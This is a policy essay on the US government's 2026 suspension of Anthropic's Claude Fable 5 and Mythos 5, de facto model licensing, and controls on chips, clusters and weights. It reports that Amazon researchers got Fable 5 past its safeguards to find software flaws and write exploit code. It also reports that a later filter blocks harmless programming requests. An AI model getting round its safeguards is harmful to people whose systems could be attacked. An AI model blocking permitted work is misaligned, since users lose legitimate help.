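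The order probably cost developers little. The Congressional Research Service expected participants to face more probing questions about their models' design and training data, and warned that federal systems holding the answers could attract attackers. Possible benefits included finding vulnerabilities and opportunities for misuse before release. None of this could start until agencies had designed the framework, which was due by 1 August.

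The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing applied only to the section that set up the framework. It did not affect the government's existing powers, including export controls.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was released to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of organisations that used it to defend computer systems. Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

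Amazon's chief executive reportedly raised the problem with the White House on 11 June. Senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take Fable 5 down voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, citing Politico. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told them the flaw was narrow. On the evening of 12 June, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals anywhere access to either model without a licence. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

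The letter gave no specific reason, but officials offered several afterwards. One called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's response to the government's concerns. Another official told Axios that the models would stay locked until the government's defences were stronger, according to SAN's *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after historic Trump administration order*. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary for export controls, later told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's assessment of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026).

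Commerce ended the ban in two stages. On 26 June it let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

There seems to be no public figure for what those 19 days cost. Anthropic said it was recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. They could still use its older models, so each lost only the difference between Fable 5 and the next best alternative. Businesses had to find replacements without notice. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they needed controls based on the nationality of their AI users. The order also hurt some of the people it was supposed to protect. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models weakened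 the cyber capabilities of American allies.

Investors had reason to worry too, because Anthropic was preparing to go public. A forecaster at FutureSearch lowered the estimated chance of an IPO before late May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. The IPO went ahead on 19 November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Anthropic's prospectus still listed the June order as the kind of government action that could recur and damage its reputation, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

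The episode continued to affect programmers after the models came back. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, causing small interruptions.

It is much less clear what the order prevented. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that several could identify the same flaws and all of them could write the same attack code. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could do both. If those results are right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have switched to another model, and the order prevented very little harm of this kind.

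Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw. However, the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, notes that more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same argument in an open letter. The government may also have had evidence that it didn't publish. The pressure seems to have had some effect, since Anthropic strengthened its safeguards and promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about misuse.

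If the shutdown cost the public $500 million, to use an invented figure, it was worthwhile if it removed a 1-in-200 chance of a $100 billion disaster. That would be a reasonable precaution against a model with dangerous abilities that no other model had, but a risk that large is hard to believe of a technique that gave attackers nothing new. On the public evidence, the order looks more like a wrongful refusal than a decision that prevented harm.

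### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it first gave the model to about 20 government-approved companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been previewing the model with officials for the past month. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress.

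The delay was therefore about 12 days. That would cost about $30 million for a model that earned as much as Tern's, and presumably far more for GPT-5.6. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI complained that the process kept the best tools from users, businesses and defenders, and said it shouldn't become the norm. OpenAI cooperated because it thought this was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks.

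The 12 extra days gave the government and the selected companies more time to find problems. OpenAI believed that Sol, the strongest version, was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks. It also judged the model below the "critical" level in its own safety policy. Neither OpenAI nor the government has said publicly whether the extra testing found anything serious, so outsiders can't tell whether the delay improved safety.

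Lee (2026) writes in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that people had wondered whether the government was singling out Anthropic with the June order. Once OpenAI was also waiting for approval, it looked more like a policy for the whole industry.

Analysts call the policy licensing in practice because it now has most of the features of a licence. The government kept one company's models off the market, decided when another could launch widely, and attached conditions. DW reports that Lutnick lifted the June controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on future models and report malicious activity, and said Commerce could reimpose them if Anthropic broke those promises or circumstances changed. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew it had "tools at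 our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

### A framework that nobody can read

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. The framework was still secret in mid-October. Outsiders didn't know, among other things, which models it covered or who could see it, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026). In June, the Foundation for American Innovation had complained that even the administration didn't seem to know what would make it comfortable with releasing a model as capable as Mythos.

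A developer that doesn't know the standard may spend too much on safeguards that officials don't care about, or too little on the ones they do. It may also decide that it gains more from talking to officials than from improving the model. According to Just Security, the law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach agencies early to improve their chances of becoming a "trusted partner". That was sensible advice for its clients, and it favours companies that already have lawyers and contacts in Washington.

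Early access to the models has become valuable because a software company that has it can find flaws in its products before a rival that doesn't. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, says that roughly 100 organisations had early access and that the government had published no criteria for choosing them. This is close to the division between insiders and everyone else that Howard predicted in 2023. Anthropic had created such a division before the government did, by limiting Mythos to selected partners.

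Officials could also abuse the power to approve models. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration could demand concessions from a developer whose revenue depends on its approval, and that later demands could restrict free speech. The Center for American Progress describes hypothetical cases in which one political party gets early access before an election while the other doesn't, or a president holds back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family has invested. The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

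Secrecy makes it hard for a government to prove that it acted fairly, even if it did. In February the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" during a dispute over military use of its models, and a federal judge later found that the label was an unconstitutional abuse of power. According to the Brennan Center, the June order raised questions about whether that dispute had played a part. Allies of the administration denied that it had. A published standard and a written finding would have let people judge for themselves.

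Foreign customers may respond by looking for other suppliers. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models abroad. That is a forecast, and two short interruptions may not make many customers switch, though repeated ones might.

### Which costs come from secrecy

Even under a fair licensing law, developers would have to prepare applications, some harmless models would be delayed, and officials would sometimes refuse one by mistake. But licensing doesn't require a 90-minute deadline, an unknown standard or a private list of approved customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair process set by law, but said the order didn't meet that description.

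The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence to export something. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. But Fable 5's users receive only its answers, not its weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat those answers as a release of the technology. The government could reply that rivals can use a model's answers to train a copy. In addition, the rule Commerce cited was about military intelligence in particular countries, while the order covered foreign nationals from every country.

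Kessler confirmed that other departments hadn't reviewed the letter, and said they didn't need to. Four House members from both parties had already sent Lutnick 12 questions in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether other models had the same abilities, whether the government had tested those models against the same standard, and who would decide when Fable 5 could return. A good licensing law would answer most of those questions before anyone applied for a license.

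An appeal process can determine whether licensing is worthwhile. In the earlier example, requiring a licence for the strong model produced a net loss of $197 million when the authority wrongly refused 5% of safe models. If a quick appeal reversed half of those refusals, their cost would fall from $495 million to about $248 million, and licensing would produce a net gain of about $50 million. If appeals also led to the release of one in ten of the dangerous models that the authority had caught, the gain would shrink to about $10 million.

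An authority can publish its standard without publishing its tests. De Mooy cites as a precedent older export rules, under which the government for decades published the strength of encryption that required a licence but kept its methods of assessment secret. An AI authority could publish the abilities that trigger a review, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without human help, while keeping the test questions classified. Stern's evidence on medical devices suggests that publishing the standard would make reviews shorter as well as fairer.

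De Mooy would also let a developer release its model after a fixed review period, unless the government invoked a specific legal power and explained why. If the month of previews had counted as the review, GPT-5.6 could have launched to everyone on 26 June. But approval by default could let a dangerous model out before anyone had finished testing it.

The Atlantic Council proposes letting officials suspend a model in an emergency only after they make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm," which they would have to send to Congress within 48 hours. The suspension would end after 30 days unless they had new evidence. The time limit wouldn't have helped Anthropic, whose models were back after 19 days. The requirement for a written finding might have helped, because no one has publicly shown that Fable 5 was causing broad harm. But requiring ongoing harm would also stop officials from acting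 on a credible warning, which is the main reason to have an emergency power. A better rule would let them act on strong evidence that serious harm was imminent, and make them show that evidence to a judge within days.

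## Registering or licensing chips, computing clusters and model weights

By the time a government licenses a finished model, the developer has already spent its money and someone may already have stolen the weights. The government can instead require registration or a licence for the components. The success of this approach depends on whether officials can count the components and keep someone from getting them, and on whether a few of them account for most of the value.

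| Component | Can officials count it? | Can they deny access? | Do a few items carry most of the value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, by serial number | Yes before sale, with difficulty afterwards | No |
| Clusters | Yes, they are large and use a lot of power | Yes, through the owner or cloud company | Yes |
| Model weights | Only while few people hold the file | Yes before publication, hardly at all afterwards | Yes, one file can carry all of it |
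| Datasets | Poorly, because anyone can split or merge them | Only private ones | A few, often only in combination |
| Algorithms | No | Only while they are secret | A few, often clear only years later |
| Agent software | Poorly, because it changes constantly | Only while it is private | A few, mostly when paired with a strong model |

### Counting chips

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and might reach 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, a single chip would need about 2,850 years to train Tern's model. To finish between February and April, Tern would need about 12,000 chips. No individual chip is worth a licence review, so the case for licensing a few important items applies only once someone gathers thousands of chips in one place.

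Random sampling works much better for auditing chips than for estimating the value of AI models, because chips are so alike. Suppose a data centre has registered 10,000 chips and secretly sold 100. An inspector who asks to see the chips for 300 randomly chosen serial numbers has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

Advanced chips also have few manufacturers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the chip supply chain with trade in nuclear equipment. Nuclear suppliers control civilian goods that could also help build a bomb, and each of these goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. A government can therefore reach nearly every advanced chip by regulating a handful of firms.

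### How chip export licences work

The United States licenses exports of advanced chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, rates chips by "total processing performance" (TPP). This is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 1,000 × 16, or 16,000.

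In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on chip sales to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials decide case by case on chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory speed, such as Nvidia's H200, which they previously presumed they would refuse. The exporter must certify that the sales won't make American customers wait longer and that its shipments to China won't exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample of the goods.

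Several of these conditions protect American supply and have little to do with whether anyone trains a dangerous model. Countries use export licensing mostly to compete with each other, which limits how much a safety regulator can learn from it.

It also left a gap, because a Chinese company could rent chips in Singapore without importing any. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026.

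A rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to close this gap. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies that have their headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another listed country. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A data centre also needs permission to start serving such customers with chips already in place, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

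The rule also requires a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips are for. American-owned recipients in those countries are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports.

The rule's legal basis is shaky. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power wasn't an export, because nothing reaches the customer. It had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it power over such services. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS issued the rule even though Congress hasn't passed the bill.

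### The diffusion rule

The November rule also formally ended the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a much more ambitious scheme usually called the diffusion rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security published it in January 2025, days before the Biden administration left office. It sorted countries into three tiers. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, 18 close allies could buy chips almost freely, while arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia could buy none. Most other countries faced caps, which they could raise by meeting security standards or making an agreement with the US government.

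The Trump administration announced in 2025 that it would scrap the rule, calling it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", and never enforced it. Yet its replacement is stricter on small orders. WilmerHale notes that the diffusion rule let companies export more than 24 million TPP (total processing performance) as a small order without a licence.

Commerce also drafted a rule that would have placed stricter requirements on larger clusters, but withdrew it in March 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have qualified for quick approval. Medium-sized projects would have had to accept inspections, and an operator with 200,000 or more chips in one country would have needed talks between governments. Scaling the requirements this way seems right, since large clusters are what matter. But the draft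 would also have made the largest buyers invest in American data centres, a commercial demand that does not improve safety.

### Whether chip controls have worked

An essay in Lawfare calls chip controls "a cautionary tale". It argues that after three years of restrictions, the gap between American and Chinese AI had narrowed, and Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter. Part of the explanation, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), is that developers short of chips can get more from better algorithms and model designs.

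Popularity on OpenRouter partly reflects low prices, though, and nobody can observe how strong Chinese models would be without the controls. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, released in early 2025, was 23 times that. The controls have probably held down training compute in China but had a much smaller effect on what the models can do.

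Smuggling weakens the controls further. Singh reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from sale to China.

### Tracking a chip after it ships

Export licences are less effective when exporters don't know where the chips end up. Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identity in a registry, then recording each change of owner and conducting random audits. The proposal would later add verification features to the chips.

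The Chip Security Act would move the United States in this direction by requiring, within a year of becoming law, that advanced chips sent abroad have a mechanism for detecting diversion. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be an inspection, a statement from the company or a location signal.

A location signal works by timing how long a chip takes to answer a challenge that only it can answer, sent by a trusted server in, say, Singapore. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so an answer within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. A slow answer is much weaker evidence, since a bad connection could also explain it. The check also doesn't show who is using the chip, so a chip in Singapore would pass even if a Chinese company were renting it and using it remotely from Shanghai.

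In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called such mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says the company's representatives told him privately that chip tracking is feasible (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia has since announced that it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its processors' location, which makes it hard to defend the claim that the mandates are infeasible.

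Inspections, as drafted, may be the weaker option. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so an operator could prepare for them. The calculation with 300 serial numbers also fails if the operator learns beforehand which 300 the inspector will choose.

By early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill and the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence package. Eastland notes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Congress has passed that package every year for half a century, but neither bill is law yet. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It also covers remote access, so passing it might settle some of the doubts about the November rule.

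### Clusters and their customers

A cluster of 12,000 chips is much easier to find than a suitcase of them because it needs a building, a large power supply and fast connections between the chips. Belfield expects frontier training to involve only five to ten of the world's largest companies. Registering clusters lets a government learn who is able to train a frontier model before anyone has trained it.

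President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report large models and computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, equal to about 100,000 H100s. At 40% of full speed, a cluster that size could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the order's threshold for reporting models, in about a month. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government collect information from industry. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* notes that officials had mostly used this power for one-off surveys, which made a continuing duty to report unusual.

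In January 2024 Commerce also proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. In September it proposed requiring developers and cluster owners to report quarterly. Neither proposal became a final rule, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting duties.

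Customer checks returned in November 2026 through export controls. Exporters must find out how a foreign data centre screens its customers, including who owns or controls them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that if the data centre can't or won't explain, the exporter is presumed to have known about any forbidden use. Because the rule applies to exports, it appears not to cover foreign companies that rent chips inside the United States, which the 2024 proposal was written to cover. Malaysia plans to make its data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, which would come close to a national register of clusters.

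A developer could try to avoid the checks by renting 700 chips from each of 18 companies, so that every provider stays below the threshold. Training a model this way would be very slow, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. The November rule also adds together data centres that are linked to work as one. Splitting works much better for running a finished model, because each copy can answer its users without exchanging data with the others.

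The low threshold is useful for catching fine-tuning on small clusters, which a threshold of 100,000 chips would miss. Training Tern's model from scratch on 750 H100s would take nearly four years, but fine-tuning it with 1% of the original compute would take only about two weeks.

### Model weights before and after publication

Tern's 400 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, make an 800-gigabyte file. It would fit on a pocket-sized drive, and a fast office connection could copy it in about 11 minutes. The file contains everything that makes the model worth $900 million a year, apart from Tern's brand and customers.

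Before a developer publishes a model's weights, a law can require better security at the data centre that holds them. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A law can also require developers to get permission before moving weights to a foreign data centre. The diffusion rule did this for closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but the November rule abolished the requirement. American export law now has no standing control written for model weights, although Commerce can still send a single company a letter, as it did to Anthropic in June.

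A regulator's last chance to control a model's weights comes when the developer is deciding whether to publish them. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released its weights on 27 July. A Chinese regulator with doubts about the model would have had those 11 days to intervene, plus any warning it got before the announcement.

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that once a model's weights are published, export rules can work only at particular chokepoints. American export rules generally don't apply to software that anyone can freely obtain, but officials could still press websites to stop hosting the weights or cloud companies to stop offering the model.

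Regulators could also try to control the hardware that models run on. But a model with 2 trillion weights, compressed to four bits each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, which fits in the 1,128 gigabytes of memory on a single server with eight H200 chips. Limits on large clusters would stop a criminal from running thousands of copies at once, but they would do almost nothing to stop one patient person who needs a single good answer about a pathogen.

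A register of weights could store each file's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents. Investigators who found an exact copy on a suspect's computer could then trace it to its developer. Fine-tuning changes the fingerprint, so the register would be least useful for tracing altered copies, which are the main concern.

### Datasets, algorithms and agent software

Datasets are the hardest components to register, partly because it is hard to decide what counts as one item. A collection of virology papers could be registered as one dataset or as 50,000. Collections can also be merged quickly, which makes the register out of date.

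The value of an algorithm also tends to become clear late. When Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, they tested it mainly on translation. It later became the basis of nearly every leading language model. An official reviewing algorithms that year would have had little reason to single it out from thousands of others, and even then could not have kept the idea secret, because it was already public.

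Combinations of tools would be even harder to regulate. The checking program alone could only spot mistakes, but it made a weak model much better at the 100-step attack. A register of 1,000 such tools would contain 499,500 possible pairs and far more groups of three.

For ordinary datasets, algorithms and agents, a general register would probably take more work than it was worth, even if each entry took ten minutes. A supporter could argue that officials needn't predict anything, because they could collect entries now and search them after an accident, as police search vehicle records. Vehicle records work because a number plate stays on the car, but people rewrite and rename software all the time, and whoever built a tool for an attack has no reason to register it.

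A narrower duty looks more promising. It could apply only to data that is already secret or restricted, or to tools with a plainly dangerous purpose. Or it could take effect only when a particular event occurs, such as a sale.

### China's draft as a test

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Chinese law firm, counts six that would be banned from export and 17 that would need a licence. The bans would cover software that writes malicious code and adapts it to avoid detection. The licences would cover some agent technology, chip designs and methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI processors, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

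The licensing rules are still a draft, but a duty to register took effect the same day. According to etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), a company must file the parties' details, the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected price before exporting any listed technology. The duty applies to sales of ownership, licensing deals and foreign takeovers, but not to algorithms that stay in the country.

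This avoids most of the problems with a general register. Deals are easier to count than ideas, and a buyer's offer shows officials which technology is valuable, so they don't have to guess. Lemley saw the same advantage in examining patents only on request. China has some experience with the method. It added algorithms to the list in 2020, after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its American business was sold, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

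ChinaTalk found no earlier case in which a revision of the list came with an interim register, and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. This reading fits both Hadfield's argument that registration gives governments the information they need before they regulate and Friedman's warning that registration leads to licensing.

Filing seems to be quick so far. A social media account run by China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing within a week, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. But the state has an interest in making the process look quick, and two prominent companies may get faster service than an unknown one. Exporters also have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, so outsiders can't tell how many failed to file.

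The draft's criteria for which models count are less convincing. A model's core technology would need a licence if training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP, if the model has at least 2 trillion weights, or if it ranks in the world's top ten on any of five measures, including performance, usage and safety. ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model above the compute threshold and four above the size threshold. A developer could stay below the size threshold by building a model with 1.9 trillion weights. The five top-ten lists could cover as few as ten models or as many as 50, and a cheap, popular model could qualify on usage alone.

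The draft would ban the export of models trained on the state's "core data" and require a licence for those trained on "important data", with an exemption if the important data made up no more than 0.1% of the training data. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 15 billion, enough for 1.5 million scientific papers of 10,000 tokens each, so the share is almost useless as a measure of danger. The draft adds better conditions, including that the data didn't substantially improve the model's ability to develop core technology in the relevant field, but checking them requires the kind of testing the percentage was meant to avoid.

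The most important exemption is for technology that is already public, and the commerce ministry plans automatic licences for new open-source releases. Using a Chinese model through an app or a programming interface wouldn't count as an export, but installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers would. This makes sense if the purpose is to protect trade secrets and give Beijing a say in foreign takeovers, but it is nearly backwards as a safety measure, because publishing the weights is the one transfer that nobody can reverse. The diffusion rule had the same exemption for open weights.

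### Controlling components or models

Component controls apply early and to companies that are easy to find, but regulators can't tell from a chip alone what it is for. A cluster that could train Tern's model could also forecast the weather or design drugs, and its owner may rent it out for all three purposes within a year. The November rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content. This spares some harmless users, but it also requires somebody to verify what the chips are being used for.

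Suppose one in 20 large clusters is about to train a strong model, and each has 12,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour. If all 20 sit idle for 30 days while officials consider a licence, the lost rent is about $346 million. In the earlier example, reviewing one strong model prevented $400 million of expected harm by catching half of the dangerous ones. If a cluster reviewer, who has no model to test, catches a quarter, she prevents $200 million of harm, and the net loss is $146 million even if she never wrongly refuses anyone. The licence would be worthwhile if her refusals were accurate enough and she either decided in five days, which would cut the lost rent to about $58 million, or reviewed applications while the data centre was still under construction.

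Registering clusters avoids the wait and could also help officials find developers missing from a model register. If Tern trained its model without telling anyone, the company that rented it 12,000 chips for three months would still have the contract. An official who compared the two registers would know whom to contact, but would not find a start-up that fine-tuned a downloaded model on a single server.
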